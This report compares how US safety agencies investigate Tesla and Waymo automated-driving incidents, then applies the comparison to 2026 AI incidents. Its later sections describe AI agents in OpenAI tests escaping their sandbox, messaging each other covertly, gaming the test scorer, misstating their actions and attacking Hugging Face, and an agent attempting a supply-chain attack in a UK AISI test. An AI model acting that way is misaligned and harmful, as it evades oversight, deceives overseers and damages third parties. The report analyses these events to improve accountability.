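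NTSB chairman Sumwalt removed Tesla from the investigation the next day. In a letter to Musk, he objected that Tesla's statement was incomplete and speculated about the cause (NTSB, 2018). Until the board adopts its final report, only NTSB staff may disclose findings, and they may release only verified facts.

Tesla insisted that it had withdrawn first, saying it believed in transparency and could not accept an agreement that stopped it from releasing information for over a year. It accused the NTSB of caring more about headlines than safety and of giving the press incomplete information while preventing Tesla from "telling all the facts". It promised to complain to Congress. It also stressed that the NTSB was only an advisory body and that the actual regulator was NHTSA, whose 40 percent figure it cited.

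The NTSB explained the rule by saying that incomplete releases often lead to "speculation and incorrect assumptions about the probable cause", according to ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine. Tesla's April statement, for example, gave only part of the explanation. The board later agreed that Huang was not paying attention, but Autopilot had also steered the car out of its lane. The statement also no longer mentioned that the warnings had come earlier in the drive, so a reader could easily have thought the car had warned Huang about the barrier.

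Tesla still had a reasonable complaint. A party to an NTSB investigation has to clear its comments with the agency, while a family's lawyers and the press can discuss the crash for a year or more, and by then potential customers and jurors may have made up their minds. The NTSB's early releases can also mislead people, as the press coverage of the Katy crash showed. But a manufacturer that expects a lawsuit has an interest in publishing the driver's mistakes first, and outsiders cannot check whether it selected fairly, because only the manufacturer can read the data.

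Removal was a mild penalty. Tesla lost its place alongside the investigators but was then free to speak. The NTSB still expected Tesla to answer requests for data, and Tesla remained a party to two other investigations, according to Auto Connected Car News (2018). The board could have subpoenaed the logs, but a subpoena might not have brought an engineer willing to explain them. The board needed Tesla's help more than the penalty implied, which may be why it warned Musk before acting.

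### What the public can see

*Tesla Submits Partial Response In NHTSA Probe But It's Confidential* (Mihalascu, 2021) reports that Tesla asked NHTSA in October 2021 to keep its answers about Autopilot confidential, and that the agency raised concerns the same month that Tesla was limiting what drivers testing Full Self-Driving could disclose about safety problems.

A company answering NHTSA may hand over designs competitors would like to see, and federal law protects genuine trade secrets. That protection probably makes companies less likely to fight broad requests, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge why NHTSA closed a case. The data behind the 40 percent figure became public only after a lawsuit.

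Under NHTSA's 2025 order, a company can claim confidentiality for only three items in a crash report: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Everything else becomes public, apart from personal details. But those three items are among the most useful for understanding what went wrong. NHTSA says it cannot give protected information even to state governments, some of which have to decide whether a fleet may keep operating.

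Once the facts are ready, the NTSB publishes much more through its public docket, where Sumwalt also put his letter removing Tesla. The board also publishes replies to its recommendations. In its letter to Ford about BlueCruise, the NTSB warned that it would treat any response marked confidential as no response.

The NTSB and NHTSA restrict information in opposite ways. The NTSB controls what parties say during an investigation, then makes most of the file public. NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not stop a company from talking to the press, but NHTSA may never release much of what the company tells it. A manufacturer that wants to publish favourable facts early and keep the rest private will find a NHTSA defect inquiry more comfortable than an NTSB investigation, at least until the inquiry leads to a recall.

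### Whether parties shape the findings

Critics of the party system worry about letting a company help investigate its own product. In 2000 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found that the system worked well enough in most cases. But it warned that parties facing lawsuits have a conflict of interest that "may jeopardize, or be perceived to jeopardize, the integrity of the NTSB investigation" (quoted in Featherston and Sterman). The NTSB also has few staff to check what parties tell it. Its aviation office has fewer than 100 investigators for more than 1,200 events a year, and from 2015 to 2023 the board sent nobody to the scene of about one in five fatal aviation crashes.

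Joe Sedor, an adviser in that office, replied, "We do not delegate the investigation." Parties supply facts but take no part in the board's analysis. The board also has little choice but to rely on them for facts, since only the manufacturer may know how a system works.

The BlueCruise investigation supports Sedor. Ford was a party in the San Antonio case, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, and the board still blamed weaknesses in Ford's driver monitoring and speed controls. Investigators also checked Ford's suggestion that a loss of electrical power might have stopped the BlueCruise module from recording the crash. Police photographs and body-camera footage showed the car's hazard lights flashing, so it still had power after the crash.

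Investigators never found out why the module had failed. Police footage could cast doubt on Ford's explanation, but it could not replace the missing data. A party to an investigation may influence the evidence most when it decides what its product will record, years before the investigation begins.

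## Software defect or operating failure: Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's robotaxis have no drivers, but people still help run them. When the software cannot resolve a situation, the car can send a question to a remote assistance agent, who replies with information or advice. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses. The company traced the problem to its software, fixed it and filed a recall. The incidents continued, and in one, an agent had given the car a wrong answer.

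### The fault and the fix

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a school bus while students were getting off. The bus's red lights were flashing, and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side, was out. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October. NHTSA's opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists a media report as the only source for the inquiry. The agency thought it highly likely that there had been other such incidents, because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

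NHTSA's usual sources tend to miss this kind of failure. The crash-reporting order does not apply to a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone, and Waymo owns the cars, so there are no private owners to complain. Most of the evidence came from Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm. By 20 November the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars that school year, or 1.5 a week, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*.

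Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company programs its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path.

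Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in such incidents, and the company installed a fix in its cars between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had a fix, whether it planned to file a recall, and whether it would stop operating while students were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall eight days later, and the company filed it on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. It did not suspend service. When it announced the recall, Waymo said it believed the fixes it had already made were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

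The recall therefore put no new software on the road, but critics have sometimes counted it as a second fix. The district complained in January that violations had continued after both the November update and the December recall, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Koopman wrote that Waymo seemed to have two failed fixes, though the recall filing describes only one.

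Five of the district's 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to it on 5 November to say that updates were in place. The rollout had only begun that day, so some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. These five incidents are therefore weak evidence that the fix failed. Violations after 17 November are much better evidence.

The recall filing linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November. Austin alone had documented more violations than that. Some of the violations not linked to the fault may never have led to a citation. If Waymo had traced them to different causes, the filing did not identify those causes.

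### The morning of 12 January

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. The incident that the NTSB has described in most detail happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The road has two through-lanes in each direction and no median. It was daylight and the weather was clear. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report released on 3 March, gives this sequence:

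1. A westbound school bus stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights strobing and two stop arms out.
2. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three cars passed the bus in the lane next to it.
4. The Waymo sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another car passed the bus, this time on the Waymo's side of the road.
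6. The agent replied "No".
7. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people. Nobody was hurt.

Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote that the passing traffic prompted the Waymo to ask for help. The NTSB gave only the order of events and did not explain why the car asked. It also did not publish what the agent could see or how long the agent took to answer.

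The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. Two days after the preliminary report, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the article correctly described the investigation as ongoing. The agent's answer was wrong, but the NTSB still has to work out why the agent gave it and why one wrong answer was enough to move the car.

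### Four explanations and what a recall can change

| Explanation | What happened on 12 January | What might prevent a repeat | Could a recall require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | The car moved while the stop arms were out | Software that keeps the car still until the arms fold in | Yes |
| Agent's error | The agent answered "No" | Retraining, or a second agent to check the answer | Only the software that requests the check |
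| Badly designed question | One yes-or-no question covered two facts | A clearer prompt | Probably |
| Poor staffing or training | Unknown | Standards for hiring, training and workload | Doubtful |

The recall was supposed to fix cars that stop for a school bus and then drive on too soon. In the recall filing, the cause was a car mistakenly calculating that it was in the way, but on 12 January the car moved after an agent's reply. On the facts published so far, the November fix could have worked as Waymo intended without preventing this incident. The software may still have been at fault, because the car had detected enough to stop and its software then allowed it to proceed on a one-word answer.

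The agent's mistake may be less careless than it sounds. At least one car passed the bus while the agent was considering the question, and someone who sees other cars pass might assume that the bus's signals are off. A poor view of the bus could also explain the mistake. Nobody outside the investigation can judge without the video that the agent saw.

The question was also poorly worded. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the agent was not told that the car would then drive on. A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past children instead of leaving it empty and waiting for a minute. A safer design would make "No" harder to give, for example by asking a second agent to confirm it. If each agent is wrong once in 100 times and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only once in 10,000.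 The real gain would be smaller, because two people looking at the same bad video tend to make the same mistake.

Little is public about how Waymo hires and trains its agents. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* says that Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about remote assistance and all of them refused to disclose how often their agents intervene. Markey found that Waymo was the only one using agents overseas and that a substantial share of its agents had no US driver's licence. These findings are a fair reason for concern about the service, but they do not explain what happened on 12 January, when the agent was in Michigan.

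A recall can clearly change the software in the car, including when it sends a question to remote assistance and what it does with the answer. NHTSA has also asserted a right to examine the rest of the system. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 3 December, defined the system under investigation as including anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to the driving. Its first question was about the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car pass a stopped bus. The agency also requested video of any agent's involvement and an account of how Waymo changes the screens its agents use. The letter came almost six weeks before the Austin incident. Waymo's recall filing, a week after the letter, did not mention remote assistance.

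Training and staffing are harder to address through recalls, because defect law covers vehicles and equipment, not workers. However, recalls have changed how Waymo operates. According to a recall letter from NHTSA, Waymo found that its cars might drive into closed freeway construction zones and restricted freeway driving until it had a software remedy. In another recall, over flooded roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure, according to NHTSA (2026). Waymo could similarly have kept its cars off some Austin streets at school times while it looked for the remaining causes.

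The NTSB can recommend that anyone change any of these things. Koopman argues that this is the main value of its investigation, since other companies could learn lessons that Waymo would otherwise keep to itself. But Waymo would not have to follow a recommendation on training, just as Tesla did not have to follow the board's 2017 recommendations.

### Waymo's safety claims

None of the school bus incidents involved a collision, and Waymo stressed in its recall filing that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in January 2026 that he was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal. The company also says it has 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks, as quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught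 illegally passing school buses*.

The pedestrian figure, if correct, is a serious argument for keeping the cars on the road, but it does not measure how they behave around school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo breaks school bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, which could be true even if the pedestrian figure is correct. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass buses, but the filing does not give the figures, so outsiders cannot check how Waymo compares with human drivers on illegal passing, the comparison that matters most here.

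The recall also exposed a weakness in relying on past mileage. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that introduced the fault, so those miles came from earlier software without the fault.

Austin recorded thousands of stop-arm violations that school year, and officials attributed the vast majority to human drivers. Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that people tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, since a fleet meets far more school buses than any one driver. His complaint is stronger if the fleet counts as a single driver, because every car runs the same software and Waymo can correct them all at once.

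Riggs, an expert interviewed in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, argued in Waymo's favour that once the company patches an error, the fleet should not repeat it. He had also looked into the Austin cases and thought that they differed and that Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them. If the cases do differ, a patch for one cause would leave the others in place.

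### Checking whether the fix worked

Waymo had already repaired every recalled vehicle when it filed the recall, so the usual count of repaired vehicles could not show whether the fix worked. Waymo wrote that it had validated the fix before sending it out but did not describe the tests, so the public evidence is how the cars behaved afterwards.

Austin's figures are too small to show whether Waymo's performance improved. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, five more than on 20 November. If school holidays took up three of those eight weeks, the rate was about one violation per school week, down from 1.5. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, there would be a 24 percent chance of five or fewer violations in that period. The earlier average may also be too low, because the faulty software reached most of the fleet only in mid-September. If all 19 earlier violations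 happened after that, the earlier rate was about two a week and the chance falls to about 7 percent. Waymo's claim in January of a "material improvement" was plausible, but violations continued. Another occurred on 25 March, and the NTSB added it to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 after more than a year and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when the fix was complete. It will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

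How damning that is depends on how long NHTSA was counting. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the nine school weeks before the fix and 60 in the 30 school weeks after it. Most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers. But if the total includes Austin's first 19 violations, NHTSA must know of many later incidents that are not public.

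Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation usually requires a camera or a witness. Koopman thinks most of the known incidents come from Austin largely because its buses have cameras.

The best measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each car had had, so the agency may be able to calculate this rate. To be 95 percent confident that the cars fail less than once in 10,000 encounters, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters in a row without a violation. Earlier encounters may no longer count after each new software release.

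Neither agency appears to have published anything further on the cause. NHTSA's eight-month target for the query runs until July 2027. NTSB investigations usually take 12 to 24 months, so this one would end between January 2027 and January 2028.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, the day the NTSB announced its school bus investigation, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. The car had been travelling at 17 mph, and Waymo says it braked to under 6 mph before contact. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road.

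NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26001, five days later. The agency is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, whether it obeyed speed limits, and how Waymo responded after the impact, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The NTSB is investigating the probable cause. NHTSA's question about caution is much broader than whether a part broke, and the NTSB will probably have to answer a similar question.

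The two agencies describe the scene differently. NHTSA wrote in January that the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the school and the Waymo car, says she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign, then crossed in front of that car and behind an SUV. The difference matters for judging whether the Waymo car was cautious enough, because a queue of parents' cars outside a school is an obvious place for a child to step out.

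The speed question is close. The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. A car at 17 mph covers that distance in 1.6 seconds, so the Waymo may have been slightly over the 15 mph limit just before it left that zone. Even if it was not, the agencies would still have to decide whether 17 mph was slow enough beside that queue.

### What would count as a disagreement

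NHTSA might find that the November update fixed the fault described in the recall filing, while the NTSB blames the 12 January incident on remote assistance. Those findings would be compatible because they concern different causes. If the NTSB also called for better training of remote-assistance agents and NHTSA ordered nothing, the difference would mostly reflect the limits of defect law.

The agencies would really disagree if they reached opposite conclusions about the same part of the system. That part would most likely be the remote prompt, because NHTSA defines the system broadly enough to include it. If NHTSA accepted a design in which one wrong word can send a car past a stopped bus, and the NTSB found the same design inadequate, they would be disagreeing about whether Waymo had done enough to guard against a foreseeable human mistake, much as they disagreed about Tesla's warnings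 after the Williston crash. The dates would need checking first, because Waymo may have changed the prompt since January, and NHTSA could be approving a newer version than the one the NTSB criticised.

The two agencies could also disagree about the facts. NHTSA might attribute the later incidents to the fault Waymo said it had fixed, while the NTSB might attribute them to agents' answers. At least one agency would then be wrong, and Waymo's records of what each car calculated and what each agent saw should show which.

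The NTSB could find that a slower car would not have hit the girl in Santa Monica, and NHTSA could still reasonably conclude that the fleet has no defect. But if the NTSB found that Waymo's cars are generally not cautious enough around schools, and NHTSA found that they are cautious enough, the agencies' different legal roles would not explain the disagreement.

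## Who investigated the AI model incidents of 2026

NHTSA and the NTSB both have the legal power to investigate Waymo's cars. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model connected to software tools so that it can carry out long tasks with little human direction. No safety investigator like the NTSB took up the case.

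State attorneys general could act without waiting for new institutions. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August, according to the office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November under state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* sets out the case.

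Learning from the failure depended on OpenAI, which investigated itself and published a technical report on 26 August. It also invited in METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a given weakness in software. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct access to the internet. OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure their full abilities. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with safeguards on.

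Some of the tasks appear to have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves. The agents were not supposed to be in contact, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to OpenAI's testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents had reached five customer datasets.

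| | OpenAI, August | METR, August | California, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How did the agents get out, why did the safeguards fail, and what should change? | What did the agents do, how did they cooperate, and did they hide it? | Did OpenAI break state law? |
| Access | Its own systems, staff, models and training records | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, and interviews with nine researchers | Subpoenas, which California says produced little |
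| Terms | OpenAI set the scope, and outside experts assisted its lawyers | Seven agreed questions, with OpenAI allowed to redact | Court procedure |
| Conclusion | "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" | The agents were mainly trying to cheat the test's scoring | The attack was "entirely foreseeable" |
| Main audience | Industry, customers and the public | Researchers, AI developers and the public | A judge |

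### METR's terms

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, use it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim quotations in the public one. METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

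METR also disclosed that it knew its report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. An NTSB investigator has less reason to worry about this, because the board does not need an invitation to investigate.

METR's agreed scope also excluded much of what a safety investigator would want to know, including whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI had responded, and whether its planned remedies would work. In the Tempe case, the NTSB's most useful findings were about how Uber managed risk and supervised its operators. Nobody independent has published an equivalent study of OpenAI, so the public relies on the company's account of its own management and the accusations of a state that is suing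 it.

### Where the accounts conflict

OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents attacked. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks, and Hugging Face reached a similar view. METR found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many could already produce the required answer, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring process would disqualify them if it detected how they had got it, which was a check OpenAI had never switched on.

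If the agents were after solutions, OpenAI could help prevent similar incidents by protecting the solutions better. That would do little to stop agents that already have the answer and are looking for a way to make it appear legitimate.

The two accounts also seem to conflict over whether the agents falsified records. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated partly misstated what the agent had done, all in small-scale tests of the technique. OpenAI wrote that none of the manipulation it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI meant that no agent had changed a record after the event. METR found no case of that either. METR could not resolve the conflict before publication because it had not seen OpenAI's report.

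METR's analysis of the evidence also has a weakness. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, and that model had taken part in the attack. The NTSB relied on Tesla to read the car's data after the Williston crash, but METR had to rely on the product it was investigating. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that it had lied.

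California and OpenAI disagree about whether anyone should have seen the attack coming. OpenAI's own chronology is the best evidence on this:

- **May.** During training, agents began leaving each other messages through a shared software service. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both kinds of activity.
- **27 June.** A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service this way. On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
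- **5 July.** After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service, and took it offline. OpenAI later traced this to its agents.
- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests with some new restrictions. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the messages were.

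This record supports California's position on the escape, since agents had already reached the internet in May. A coordinated attack on another company by hundreds of agents was much harder to predict. NHTSA's 2017 description of Joshua Brown's long distraction as "uncommon, but foreseeable" fits the Hugging Face attack better than either side's own description. METR's report does not settle the point, because it did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

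Even if the attack was foreseeable, California must still prove that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, or that it created a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. NHTSA accepted a similar argument about Tesla's brakes, but the argument is a weak defence if the whole industry's practice is unsafe.

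### What the subpoena produced

California served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. According to the complaint, the company replied with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI did tell the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint.

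A month before the subpoena, METR had finished its work with more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The contrast with OpenAI's reply to the subpoena supports the argument that people disclose more to investigators who cannot punish them. But the description of that reply comes from OpenAI's opponent in a lawsuit, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. OpenAI had also agreed on METR's questions in advance and could redact the answers, which no company can do with a subpoena.

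OpenAI's openness may hurt it in court. The complaint puts the number of agents in the attack at about 700, the figure METR had published. Federal law keeps the NTSB's reports out of damages suits, but it does not cover reports by METR or the company itself. After the next incident, an AI company's lawyer will have a good reason to keep outside researchers away, and may prefer experts hired through a law firm because the company can sometimes keep their work out of court. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike through a law firm.

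California has sued two OpenAI entities and is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the total would be $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), a small sum for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total much larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, which could affect safety more than the penalties would.

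The advocacy groups Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents besides the Hugging Face one, including one in which an AI model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

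### The UK institute's own test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a cybersecurity test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had given the AI agents in the test access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters.

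AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the most serious one, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a piece of open-source software. AISI knows of no real-world harm.

The institute accepted some of the responsibility. It had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, which it said pushed the models towards more transgressive methods, Cyber Daily reports. It also hadn't told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that they needed this instruction after alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend.

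On 23 October AISI published a second report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. It covered why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attempt to reach victims through software they rely on.

Like OpenAI, AISI was investigating an incident it had helped to create, because it had designed and supervised the test. Its admission of mistakes deserves some weight, since it could have blamed the models alone, but the admission does not show that AISI found all its mistakes. An independent investigator would want evidence from both AISI, which knows how it set up the test, and Anthropic, which developed Mythos 5 and knows how it trained the model.

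In both the OpenAI and AISI incidents, testers gave capable models tasks that seemed to have no solution, with some safeguards off. OpenAI, METR and AISI each noticed this separately. Some researchers propose creating AI investigation bodies, and one argument for them is that they could spot such patterns sooner.

### Incident-reporting law

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

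The definition covers losing control of a model only if this causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the attack met no part of the definition. California could reply that a cybersecurity test is not designed to elicit deception of the developer, although METR found that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people.

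The European Union has two sets of rules. Article 73 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. A provider must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority and then investigate it. Under the act, most high-risk rules were to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest. The date makes no difference to the Hugging Face case, because a research model being tested internally is not a high-risk system under the act.

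Article 55 has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Unlike SB 53, the code expressly includes serious cybersecurity breaches, even if no one is hurt. The Commission's power to fine developers of these models was due to start on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. It is debatable whether the code covered the attack, because the act regulates models on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but the research model behind most of the attack was not.

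| | SB 53 | AI Act, Article 73 | EU code for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | National market surveillance authorities | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days, less for the gravest incidents | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 to 15 days for other incidents |
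| Who investigates | No separate investigator | The provider, with the authority able to act | The developer, with the AI Office able to ask for more |
| Who enforces | The attorney general | The same national authorities | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Protection for the company | Exempt from public-records requests | Confidentiality for trade secrets | Confidentiality for trade secrets |

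All of these rules limit publication somewhat, but none gives a company immunity for what it reports. Under both EU regimes, a company reports to a body that may later penalise it. In California, a separate office receives the reports, but SB 53 does not stop the attorney general from using them. Denmark's aviation law paired a duty to report with protection for the people who reported, while the AI laws have adopted only the duty.

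### What counts as a defect in an AI model

NHTSA can base a defect case on a record of failures in normal use or on a known software fault. Neither approach is easy to apply to an AI model, because its behaviour comes from training and engineers usually cannot point to a faulty line of code.

OpenAI found part of the explanation in training, where some tasks had reinforced the habit by rewarding the model for cheating or tampering with its surroundings. But it also found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. An engineer could blame the model, the missing instructions or the decision to test without them. Recall law depends on what counts as normal use, which nobody has settled for a research model in a hacking test.

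A workable definition of a model defect would probably have to include a rate. A regulator might decide, for example, that a model is defective if it attacks outside systems more than once in a million tasks under stated conditions. The regulator would also have to state whether those conditions include a task with no solution.

### Reconstructing the cause

An AI model can respond differently to the same instructions, so investigators learn little from repeating an incident once. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in one of every 1,000 runs on average. An investigator who runs the test 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). It takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the action at least once. A developer that launches 30,000 agents should expect the action to occur about 30 times.

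This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but at Hugging Face they were not. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the shared messages for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them soon joined in. An investigator who tested one agent at a time would miss this effect and might conclude that the model was far safer than it is when many agents interact.

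Replays also give AI investigators an advantage over the NTSB, which has to judge from one crash whether a condition contributed to it. AI investigators can measure the condition's effect. Suppose a model attacks in 40 of 100 replays, but in only 10 of 100 after researchers add one sentence to its instructions. That gap is much too large to be chance, so the missing sentence was a contributing factor.

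The method works only if researchers can still run the same model. By late July, OpenAI had shut down the research model that drove the attack, encrypted it and restricted access to it. That was a sensible way to contain it and preserve the evidence. But METR could not run the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. METR therefore could not test what would have stopped the agents, although it could read what they had done.

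Responsibility is also spread more widely than in most car crashes. The table lists the main conditions behind the Hugging Face attack and shows whether California's lawsuit could change them.

| Condition | Who controlled it | Could an order against OpenAI change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training that sometimes rewarded cheating | OpenAI | Yes |
| Safeguards switched off and early alerts not pursued | OpenAI | Yes |
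| Tasks with no solution | ExploitGym's developers, and OpenAI as the user of the test | Partly |
| Unknown weaknesses in the shared service | JFrog, which makes the software, and OpenAI, which ran it | Partly |
| Access credentials exposed on the internet | Users of Hugging Face and other services | No |
| Weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | No |

OpenAI reported the software weaknesses to JFrog and helped check the repairs, so one of these problems got attention without a court order. The parties do not share the blame equally. OpenAI chose to run the test and controlled the most conditions, and users who carelessly exposed their credentials could hardly have expected hundreds of agents to find them.

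### What evidence to keep

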